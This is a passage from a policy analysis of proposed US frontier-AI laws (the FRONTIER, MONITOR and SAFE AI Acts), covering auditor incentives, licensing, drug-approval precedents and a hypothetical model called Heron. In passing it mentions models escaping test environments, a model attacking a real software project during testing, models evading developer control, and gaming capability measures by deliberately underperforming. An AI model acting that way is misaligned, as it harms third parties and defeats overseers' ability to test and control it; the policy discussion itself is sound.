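AI companies will want similar protection. The July bill offered some, including a confidential reporting channel and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for assessment reports, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. Defining a near miss will be harder. An AI agent may run into blocked permissions many times a day while doing ordinary work, and a rule that counted every block would make the serious attempts hard to find.

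All of these reports would go to a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicted that the July bill would produce "an unprepared, underpowered office". An assistant secretary ranks below the July bill's Under Secretary, but confirmation would let senators question the nominee about how strictly the office would enforce the law. The confirmation requirement would also let an unwilling president stall easily by nominating nobody and leaving the work to an acting official. Trahan concedes that any oversight regime is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it", and creating the office does not by itself provide staff or tools.

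### Obernolte's absence

The July bill was a joint effort by Obernolte, its lead sponsor, and Trahan. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision as of early December, though Trahan has said the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For now, the revision lacks the Republican support that distinguished the July bill.

Obernolte's July statement gives some idea of what he might accept. He wanted oversight to focus on the largest developers, with transparency, independent evaluation and timely incident reports, and he promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Having the government assign evaluators fits this fairly well, since it makes evaluation more independent. Orders to correct particular faults fit less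 well, because a company can't know in advance what an official will order. The larger obstacle may be that the revision no longer displaces stronger state laws, although the sponsors promised in their July summary to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards.

### Why a hired auditor goes easy on its client

To keep verifiers strict with the companies that pay them, the July bill relied mainly on the threat that lenient verifiers would lose their licenses. That threat is weak in a market with about five customers.

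Suppose a verifier has N clients, each worth the same profit. A harsh report on one of them raises the chance of losing that client by p. A soft report avoids this, but carries a chance q that the government finds out and revokes the license, which costs the verifier all N clients. A verifier that cares only about money will write the soft report if

p > N × q

Suppose a harsh report would raise the verifier's chance of losing Tamarack as a client by 30 percentage points. If the verifier has ten clients, honest reporting is in its financial interest as long as the government catches more than 3 percent of soft reports. If Tamarack is its only client, the government has to catch more than 30 percent. If the government assigns the verifier and Tamarack cannot dismiss it, a harsh report does not raise the risk of losing the client, so even a small chance of discovery is enough.

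Real auditors also care about their reputations and their consciences. But the formula can make a large firm look safer than it is, because N should count the clients of the person who signs the report. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, which was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm therefore had good reason to be strict about Enron's books, but the partner in Houston who ran the account had, in effect, one client. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts, and by the end of August 2002 Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

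Congress has faced this conflict twice in finance and left the choice with the client both times. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to independent members of its board, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, who had been shopping for favorable ratings. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system. If Trahan's revision passes with real power to assign evaluators, AI developers will no longer choose their own.

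### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator takes this choice away comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its more polluting plants to submit environmental audits by private auditors. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. A lottery moved 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

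Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants no longer controlled their pay. A separate team then repeated the pollution readings at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-check.

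Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was actually over a limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

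The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a mid-ranked plant cleaner than about 58 percent of the others. This modest environmental gain came from changing who hired, paid and checked the auditors, without any change to the pollution limits. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

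### Applying the lessons to five AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The largest AI developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the Commerce Department would use the fund to pay verifiers at a published rate. American public companies already pay a similar fee to finance the board that inspects their auditors. The rate would have to be generous, because a low fixed rate would attract only the verifiers that do the least work.

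Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants. If the Commerce Department licensed three verifiers for advanced AI, but former Tamarack employees had founded one and another had no biologists, only the third could be assigned to Tamarack. Most of the benefit would still remain, because it comes from Tamarack not choosing its own verifier. But random assignment does nothing about staff who hope to work for Tamarack later, so the rules would need a waiting period before a verifier's employees could join a company they had assessed.

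Back-checks work only if there is a true answer to check against. A smokestack emits a measurable quantity of dust, and two competent teams should get similar readings on the same day. But Heron's score on the hacking tasks depends on the tester's tools and skill, so a higher score from a second evaluator doesn't prove that the first one cheated. The second team would have to repeat the original test exactly to catch invented results, then run a harder test of its own to catch weak effort. No back-check could settle whether Heron's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

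The small number of companies also makes dishonesty harder to detect. In Gujarat, the reports clustered suspiciously under the limit, and the pattern stood out because there were hundreds of plants. Five companies with two regular assessments a year would produce ten reports, so a similar pattern could take many years to appear. Regulators would have to examine individual reports much more closely, which again depends on how the new office is staffed.

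### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of the July arrangement also have good arguments. King values the "competitive incentives" of private specialists. On this view, the government controls quality through licensing, so once it has approved several verifiers as competent and independent, it gains little by choosing which one each company uses.

Tamarack also knows things about Heron that an official does not. If the model's most worrying ability is in biology, Tamarack can look for the verifier with the best laboratory scientists, whereas a lottery might assign it a team of hackers. Verifiers chosen by lottery at a fixed fee also earn the same whether or not they improve, unless the government notices and drops them.

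The choice of verifier also affects security, because a verifier with embedded access sees training methods worth billions of dollars to a rival or a foreign government. A company that chooses its verifier can refuse one with poor computer security, and keeping the same verifier for years exposes the company's secrets to fewer people than receiving a new team every year. A new team would also spend its first months learning how Tamarack works, while models may change several times a year.

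Letting the government choose the verifier also creates a conflict of interest. An official could assign a lenient verifier to a company the president likes and a hostile one to a company that has criticized the administration. Random assignment guards against this far better than discretion does. The phrase "ways to assign" could therefore describe either a safeguard against political interference or a means of it, depending on the text.

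Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the July version's "strong auditing provisions" in comments reproduced by Capitol Releases, but hoped for improvements to the text.

These arguments justify giving a developer some say in the choice, but not the only say. For a market this small, a mixed arrangement looks best. Tamarack could choose its main, embedded verifier from the licensed organizations, and the government could draw a second one by lot, pay it from a common fund and have it repeat part of the work. In the formula, this leaves p unchanged and raises q, the chance of catching a soft report. With five companies, the extra cost would be small compared with their development budgets.

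Companies may choose their own evaluators before Congress decides who should pick them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. By the time the new Congress debates assignment, the largest developers could already have auditors they chose themselves, who would not want to lose these clients to a lottery.

### Honest auditors without a fixed limit

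Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with a legal limit on how much dust a plant could emit, but the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have no such number to use. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills, "with no binding federal safety standards".

The July text requires a company to explain how it identifies its risk thresholds but doesn't set those thresholds. When Heron completes 58 hacking tasks, exceeding Tamarack's own limit of 50, Tamarack could raise the limit to 70 and publish a justification within 30 days. Even an honest, well-paid auditor chosen by lottery would then have to confirm that Heron complies with Tamarack's rules. A verifier could still object that Heron's risks outweigh its benefits, but that would be an opinion, whereas Gujarat's auditors could report a violation.

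The best reply is that the government can set binding standards after the law passes. The July bill directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. The requirements must "at a minimum" address the topics the bill lists, including risk thresholds, so the Under Secretary could arguably go further and bar companies from setting their hacking limits above 50. Companies must comply with their own frameworks, so that ceiling would bind them, and the Under Secretary could update it far faster than Congress could amend a statute.

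The new power to order corrections strengthens this reply. Each order would establish that a particular safeguard was not good enough, and other companies could learn from it, much as they learn from court decisions what counts as negligence. That works only if someone in the Commerce Department is willing to issue such orders and the government publishes enough of each one for others to follow.

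It also needs firmer legal ground than the July bill provided. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority in July as "narrow", and any company challenging a numerical limit in court would quote that word. A company fighting an order to correct its safeguards could argue that they were already adequate, and a judge would have little to measure them against. Trahan could remove much of this doubt by adding a sentence to the new text stating that the minimum requirements may include limits on a model's dangerous capabilities and on the risk that remains after safeguards.

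## The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a new model unless the government blocks it. Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a "full-on licensing regime".

Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as otherwise similar to Trahan's. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations, IVOs would carry them out, and states could keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues do not report which models the bill covers, what standard a model must meet, how long the government has to decide, or what the penalties are. The strictness of a licensing law depends heavily on those details, so for now the debate over MONITOR is mostly about licensing in general.

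### Schiff's package

Schiff's office announced MONITOR as part of a "major AI safety package" in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The office promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI "development", which could include work on a model well before it is released. Schiff was also planning a resolution in November against bailing out AI investors, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), but the resolution concerns public money rather than testing.

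MONITOR has no Republican sponsor; Hashim and colleagues count the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Like the July FRONTIER Act, MONITOR will expire with the current Congress, so Schiff will have to reintroduce it.

In September, Schiff had favored a less strict approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted the law to require this of every company. He argued that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. The MONITOR Act would go further by having the government, rather than the company, decide whether to release a model.

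Other senators had already proposed something close to this. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have banned the release of a covered model unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to comply with the program, which is easier than having to pass its tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

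An official can keep a model off the market under either a law that allows the government to block a release or one that requires approval first. The two laws differ when the official does nothing. If the office is short of staff, or its head would rather not act, the developer can release the model under the blocking law but not under the approval law.

### Heron's route to the market

Suppose Congress has passed MONITOR and it covers Tamarack, which finishes training Heron in March and hopes to sell it in June. Tamarack would like to apply early, but companies keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and an IVO that tests the March version can vouch only for that version. The approval would therefore have to specify a particular file, which is easy to do with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. It would also have to specify the safeguards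 around the model, since the same file is more dangerous without them.

The IVO then tests Heron, which solves 58 of the 100 hacking tasks. Under the July FRONTIER Act, this result might appear in a regular report months after Heron went on sale. Under MONITOR, an official would have to act on it before Tamarack could earn anything from Heron. That puts more pressure on the IVO, because each extra week of testing delays its client's sales by a week. The pressure would be greatest on an IVO that Tamarack had chosen and was paying.

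The official could approve Heron, refuse it, or, if the law allows, approve it with conditions. Conditional approval would often be the best choice. For example, the official might let Tamarack sell Heron only to security firms whose identity it has checked, until it has better safeguards against misuse.

Each of these decisions requires a standard. In their September letter, ARI and its allies asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. Under a licensing law, the government can hardly avoid setting one, because an official who must approve or reject a model applies some standard even if it is unwritten. With a written standard, Tamarack would at least know in advance whether 58 tasks is too many.

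If the official refused, Tamarack could fix the problem and apply again, or sue. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary decision, or to compel one that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and a lawsuit could easily outlast Heron's commercial life, so Tamarack would usually do better to reapply.

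The company might also be tempted to release Heron anyway. The 2025 bill set a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update thought high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The minimum fine now looks too low to do that, since it is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue. A release ban needs either fines that grow with revenue or a court order to withdraw the model.

### The precedent of drug approval

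The United States already has a strict licensing system for medicines, which began as something weaker. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but a company could usually start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days.

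In 1960 an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative, reached an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey. At the time, a new drug could go on sale by default if the FDA didn't object before a deadline. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which reset the deadline each time. Only her persistence kept the drug off the US market while doctors abroad discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval.

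Drug approval also requires the company, which knows the product best and profits from it, to produce the evidence. The FDA runs few trials itself. It receives the company's data, down to individual patients, and its own statisticians often reanalyze them. Under MONITOR, IVOs would similarly produce the evidence and the government would decide. For this to work, the Commerce Department would need the IVO's full test records and staff able to interpret them, because officials with only a summary could do little more than accept its conclusions.

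The FDA's program for medical devices is an even closer comparison. For some lower-risk devices, a manufacturer can hire an accredited outside reviewer, who sends a recommendation to the FDA for a final decision. The FDA repeated the reviewers' work so often that in 2017 it agreed to stop doing so routinely. The Commerce Department could face the same choice between duplicating the IVOs' work and trusting it too much.

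Requiring evidence can speed up the science of producing it, although officials have to make decisions on poor evidence in the meantime. Congress passed the 1938 drug law ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial, often called the first modern randomized trial of a drug. The 1962 law's requirement for well-controlled studies then helped make such trials routine. This history bears on a common objection to licensing AI models, which is that nobody yet knows how to test them well enough. The Fathom staff member who defended private verifiers in the Washington Examiner wrote that the necessary tests "don't exist yet".

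### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug trial works by counting. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably reveal it:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 95 percent

Nothing like this is possible for an epidemic that someone starts with Heron's help. That would depend on a malicious person finding a way around Heron's safeguards that the testers had missed, and testers would learn little about the chance of that by watching thousands of ordinary users. An IVO can prove that the safeguards fail by defeating them, but it cannot prove that they will hold, so approval would mean that skilled people spent a certain amount of time trying to break them and did not succeed. This is useful to know, but it is much less than the FDA knows about a new drug.

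Drugs also stay the same after approval, while developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. Tamarack might put off fixing a security flaw if every change needed a new application, but if no change did, it could get a weak model approved and then improve it into a dangerous one. Congress has already dealt with a version of this problem in medical devices, including those that run on software. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get a plan for specified future changes approved and then make those changes without applying again. Tamarack's plan might allow any update that left Heron's scores on hacking and biology below fixed limits.

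The comparison fits open-weight models even less well. A manufacturer can recall a drug, but Tamarack could never recall Heron once people had downloaded its parameters. Prior approval is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for other models. It is also harder to get right, because users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. An IVO would have to judge what Heron could do without them, and a model safe enough to sell as an online service might be too dangerous to publish. The 2025 bill's ban expressly included open-source release.

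Any such ban would invite a constitutional challenge, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require the government's permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model parameters are long lists of numbers that no human reads, so a court might treat them differently from source code. The law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it set a short deadline for the government's decision and gave developers quick access to a judge.

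### The cost of waiting

Delay is the most serious practical objection to licensing. The earlier example gave Heron benefits of $40 billion a year, so a 90-day review would seem to cost the public about $10 billion. If the aim is to prevent an epidemic that would do $10 trillion of harm, the review would have to lower the chance of one by at least

$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 1,000

That was Heron's total yearly risk under the more optimistic of the two estimates. If that estimate is right and Heron stays in use for about a year, a 90-day review is barely worth doing even if it removes all the risk.

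But the calculation omits Tamarack's previous model, which customers would keep using while they wait. If a fifth of Heron's benefits come from its advantage over that model, the wait costs $2 billion, and the review would justify that cost by lowering the chance of an epidemic by 1 in 5,000. A 30-day review would need to lower it by only a third as much. Tamarack could shorten the wait by letting the IVO start before training ends.

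The objection is therefore strong only if reviews are slow, and the FDA's record gives reason to worry that they would be. Its reviews often took more than two years until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. It now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for urgent ones. Even six months would be too slow for AI companies, which may replace their models several times a year.

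The law also needs to specify what happens when a review misses its deadline. Automatic approval would bring back the weakness of the 1938 law, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model by ignoring its application. Congress could instead allow an applicant whose review is overdue to release its model to a limited group of customers whose use the IVO can monitor. That option would not suit open-weight models, because a single customer could pass on the parameters.

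### The advantage to large companies

Licensing often protects the companies that already have licenses. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models, and critics suspected that he wanted to shut out competitors. Those critics would have taken it as a warning when Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

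The fees should be manageable if MONITOR covers only models as large as those in the FRONTIER Act. At $2 an hour for each chip, Heron's training run would cost about $170 million, and a $5 million review would add 3 percent. Waiting is harder on small companies. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has one model to sell would lose $90 million during a three-month review, while OpenAI would go on selling its older models. The FDA waives its fee for a small company's first drug application, but the start-up would need a fast review more than a lower fee. The regulator could therefore review first-time applicants before everyone else.

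### Political pressure on the licensor

An official who can refuse a license can use that power to do favors or retaliate. Schiff has reason to know this, because in August he joined a letter in which, according to Senator Gillibrand's office, senators criticized the Trump administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration's review framework is officially voluntary, and Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalize its current approach. Democrats accuse the administration of acting arbitrarily, yet this Democratic bill would give it a firmer legal basis for deciding which models Americans may use.

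Supporters can answer that the administration already exercises this power, without rules written for the purpose. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. A statute could require written reasons, apply the same tests to every company and let a judge review the result.

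That is a good argument for having a statute, but it doesn't show that the statute should require approval. King prefers the July FRONTIER Act's approach of intervening only in emergencies, which gives officials far fewer chances to abuse their power than MONITOR, which would give them one with every release.

Courts can correct abuses, but slowly. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped the FDA from letting people of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. A federal judge called her decision politically motivated and reversed it in April 2013. A 16-month delay would make most AI models obsolete, so MONITOR would need a much faster route to court than ordinary law provides to protect companies from a hostile administration.

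### Models in use before approval

A law that controls only release would not cover Heron's six weeks of internal use or any breach during testing, such as the one at Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues describe approval under the MONITOR Act as a condition of release, and they mention tests before internal deployment only for the SAFE AI Act.

Drug law requires a check before human testing as well as before sale. Before a company gives an experimental drug to its first human volunteer, it must file its plans with the FDA and normally wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The equivalent for Heron would be a short check before employees could give it access to the internet or to the company's own code. If MONITOR lacks such a check, the IVOs could partly make up for it by working inside the companies, as Schiff's September article proposed for monitors.

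Some models will already be on sale when the law takes effect. Withdrawing them all until the government had reviewed them would disrupt millions of users, but exempting them would encourage companies to release whatever they had just before the deadline. After 1962, the FDA had to review more than 3,400 drugs it had cleared under the old law. The review took about two decades and found roughly 1,000 ineffective. AI models go out of date too quickly to leave a similar backlog. An exemption should still end when a company substantially changes a model. Otherwise, Tamarack could keep improving an exempt version of Heron for years without applying for approval.

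MONITOR's ban on unapproved releases should also start only once licensed IVOs are available, as the July FRONTIER Act's duty to retain one does. If the ban began earlier, no company could get a model tested, and MONITOR would halt all new releases of the models it covers. The government needs some temporary way to examine new models until IVOs are licensed.

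## The SAFE AI Act: government testers inside the companies

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would test advanced models inside the companies that build them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave this testing to private organizations. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. In September, Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for urgent regulation, which Common Dreams covered in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). The three sponsors published an outline of the bill on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives the bill's full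 name as the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. It also promises safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency from developers and civil penalties for violations.

Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees, so any provision may change before the new Congress sees it.

### Testing before employees use a model

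According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test each model before "internal or external deployment". An evaluator working inside Tamarack would run the hacking tests before the engineers began their six weeks of using Heron. If Tamarack kept training Heron afterward, someone would have to test it again before it went on sale.

It is hard to decide when internal deployment starts. Researchers run a model constantly during training to check its progress. If every such run counted, evaluators would have to clear new versions almost daily, but if only a company-wide launch counted, a team of 30 could use Heron to write software for months without a test. It would make more sense to base the rule on what the model can access, and require a test before Tamarack connects Heron to the internet, the company's own code or customers' data.

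Even that rule would miss a model that escapes a supposedly sealed test environment. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, so evaluators would need to inspect the environment as well as the model. They would also need to be careful with their own tests, since in July 2026 a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project.

Testing on a company's premises has advantages over testing a finished product from outside. An evaluator can use a version of Heron without its safeguards, ask engineers why a test failed, and check that the file under test is the one Tamarack plans to deploy. Tamarack also doesn't have to send Heron's parameters anywhere.

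### Government standards and the power to block

Under the FRONTIER Act, Tamarack could respond to a bad hacking score by raising its own limit. SAFE would prevent this by requiring models to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI is the natural body to write them. The Commerce Secretary could then block a release that seemed, in Hashim and colleagues' words, "unacceptably dangerous".

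Suppose the government adopts Tamarack's original limit and forbids the sale of any model that can solve more than half of all hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. An evaluator tries Heron on 100 of them, and it solves 58. Because those 100 tasks are only a sample, Heron's true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 10 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 48 and 68 percent, so Tamarack could argue that Heron might be within the limit. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the margin would shrink to 5 points and that argument would fail. The standard therefore has to specify the number of tasks and who has the burden of proof. The burden of proof could matter more than the limit itself. Heron can score up to 59 on the 100 tasks and still go on sale if the government must show that it is over the limit, but no higher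 than 40 if Tamarack must show that it is under.

Developers would prefer a much narrower power. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under that draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so the government could not block a model merely for failing a government standard.

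SAFE's sponsors promise developers due process, but their announcement doesn't describe the procedure. The draft contains two powers that need different procedures. Jacobs describes one as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". In an emergency, American law often lets the government act first and hold a hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterward if the meat turned out to be sound.

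That reasoning doesn't fit an ordinary decision to block a release. Heron is not yet on sale, so the public is in no danger while Tamarack reads and answers the evaluator's findings. Tamarack should get the findings, a chance to rerun disputed tests, and a written decision, and should then be able to challenge that decision quickly in court.

### Which companies, and what is left for private auditors

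The sponsors say SAFE is for "frontier" AI and frontier labs, but neither their announcement nor Hashim and colleagues give a threshold in compute, revenue or spending. Revenue would be a particularly poor choice because the bill is meant to catch dangers before there is any product to sell.

Covering more companies would take more evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a different framework, in which CAISI would test every model before release, and warned that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. Under that framework, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

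Suppose, as a rough estimate, that five companies each put a new version into internal use every month, and that testing each version takes five evaluators two weeks. SAFE would then require 60 tests a year, or 600 person-weeks of work, which about 13 evaluators could do at 46 working weeks each. If new versions came weekly, CAISI would need 57 evaluators, and if the law also covered 20 such companies, it would need 226. Those are small numbers for a federal agency, though not many people have the skills.

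Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", which could describe government evaluators or private auditors. It would be sensible for the government to do the testing and for private auditors to check a company's records against its safety framework. An auditor reading Tamarack's logs needs to know what the company promised, but doesn't need a laboratory or a security clearance. Such auditors will probably have other work anyway, since News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

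### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE would also let CAISI slow AI development. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require them to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote this wording, conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

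They call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. Others had already proposed bans. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning a bill, with criminal penalties, to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in the same month Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry. SAFE is new in letting a regulator adjust the pace of development, so companies can continue at a rate CAISI accepts.

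The argument for such a power is that testing takes time. If evaluators need two weeks to examine Heron, their findings are useful only if Heron is still much the same model when they finish. If AI systems started improving their successors every few days, no team of evaluators could keep up, and CAISI would have to slow the company down or give up on testing in advance.

Limiting capability growth requires measuring capability, and a company under a limit would have a strong incentive to game the measure. If CAISI tracked Heron's score on a fixed set of tasks, Tamarack could train Heron to do worse on those tasks while still improving at everything else. CAISI would have to keep some of the tasks secret and change them often.

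Inputs are easier to count, but limiting one leaves the others free. Suppose CAISI lets Tamarack double its training compute each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Progress depends on both:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × gain in efficiency = 2 × 3 = 6 times a year

If Heron then takes over Tamarack's research and the efficiency gain rises to 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year under the same limit. The limit would fail in the case that most worries the sponsors. CAISI would also have to restrict the compute Tamarack uses for experiments, or the number of copies of Heron that do research.

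Human oversight could restrain automated research more directly, depending on what "meaningful" means. If copies of Heron proposed 5,000 changes to Tamarack's training code each day, 20 engineers who each spent ten minutes per change could review 960 of them in an eight-hour day. If CAISI required a person to approve every change, the work would slow to about a fifth of its speed. If it required approval only for each new training run, the engineers could finish the approvals in a morning and Heron would barely slow down.

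Under the quoted wording, a company that must "specify" its own bounds might also choose very loose ones, so CAISI would need the power to reject them. A court is more likely to uphold a strict bound if the statute plainly lets CAISI set the number, because the Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that claim great economic power from vague language.

The most obvious argument against these limits is that CAISI could slow OpenAI and Anthropic while competitors in Beijing kept going. That is a good reason to consider how far ahead American companies are when setting limits, and to seek agreements with other governments. But it is a weaker reason to deny CAISI this power altogether, because without it the government would have little to offer when negotiating those agreements.

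### Eighteen months before most duties begin

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, the main duties would begin on January 1, 2029. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

The July FRONTIER Act might be no faster than the SAFE Act, since its first regular report could arrive as late as June 2029. Still, a developer that releases a new model every four months would release four during SAFE's waiting period, and no government evaluator would be required to see any of them before release.

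An emergency power is also much less useful without people who can detect an emergency. Until 2029 the Secretary would depend largely on voluntary tests, whistleblowers and the news to learn of one. Congress could shorten this gap by starting incident reports and evaluators' access to company premises within a few months, since neither requires finished safety standards.

On this timetable, the Trump administration would write the standards but enforce them for less than three weeks, because President Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. An administration that dislikes mandatory rules could write weak ones or leave them unfinished. The next president could strengthen them, but rewriting federal rules often takes a year or more.

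### Would SAFE end open-weight releases?

The draft by Hashim and colleagues contains no explicit ban on open-weight models, but two of its provisions could make it impossible to publish the parameters of the most capable models.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so evaluators should probably judge it without them. Any open-weight model with strong enough hacking skills would then fail the safety standards.

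SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If someone downloads Heron and asks it to tidy up an office network, and Heron breaks into a neighboring hospital's network, Tamarack could have to pay for an act it had no way to see or stop. A cautious company might then decide not to publish a model, even if the government had approved the release. The bill should specify whether Tamarack stays liable after other people have altered the model, because much of the company's legal risk depends on this.

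Defenders of open-weight models have faced this kind of argument before. In July, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an industry letter opposing the limits. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick wrote in the headline that it "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The same complaint would apply to SAFE if its standards turned out to be strict.

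For now the effect would probably be limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If a closed model first exceeded the government's hacking limit in March 2029, open-weight developers could expect to reach that limit around September. Until then they could publish their best models, and the government would have six months to prepare defenses. After that, a fixed limit would keep every new open-weight model with comparable hacking skills off the market. So the objection doesn't hold for small or moderately capable models, though it would eventually hold for the strongest American ones.

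A developer in Beijing could publish its model's parameters whatever Congress decided, so American users might switch to Chinese models. The best argument for applying the standards to American developers anyway is that publishing a really dangerous model is irreversible, and a second such model would make matters worse.

The sponsors' November announcement does not mention open-weight models. A reasonable compromise would be to raise the limit for a given skill once defenses against it have improved. Banks and hospitals could use the six months to fix the weaknesses the closed models found.

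### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Energy Department

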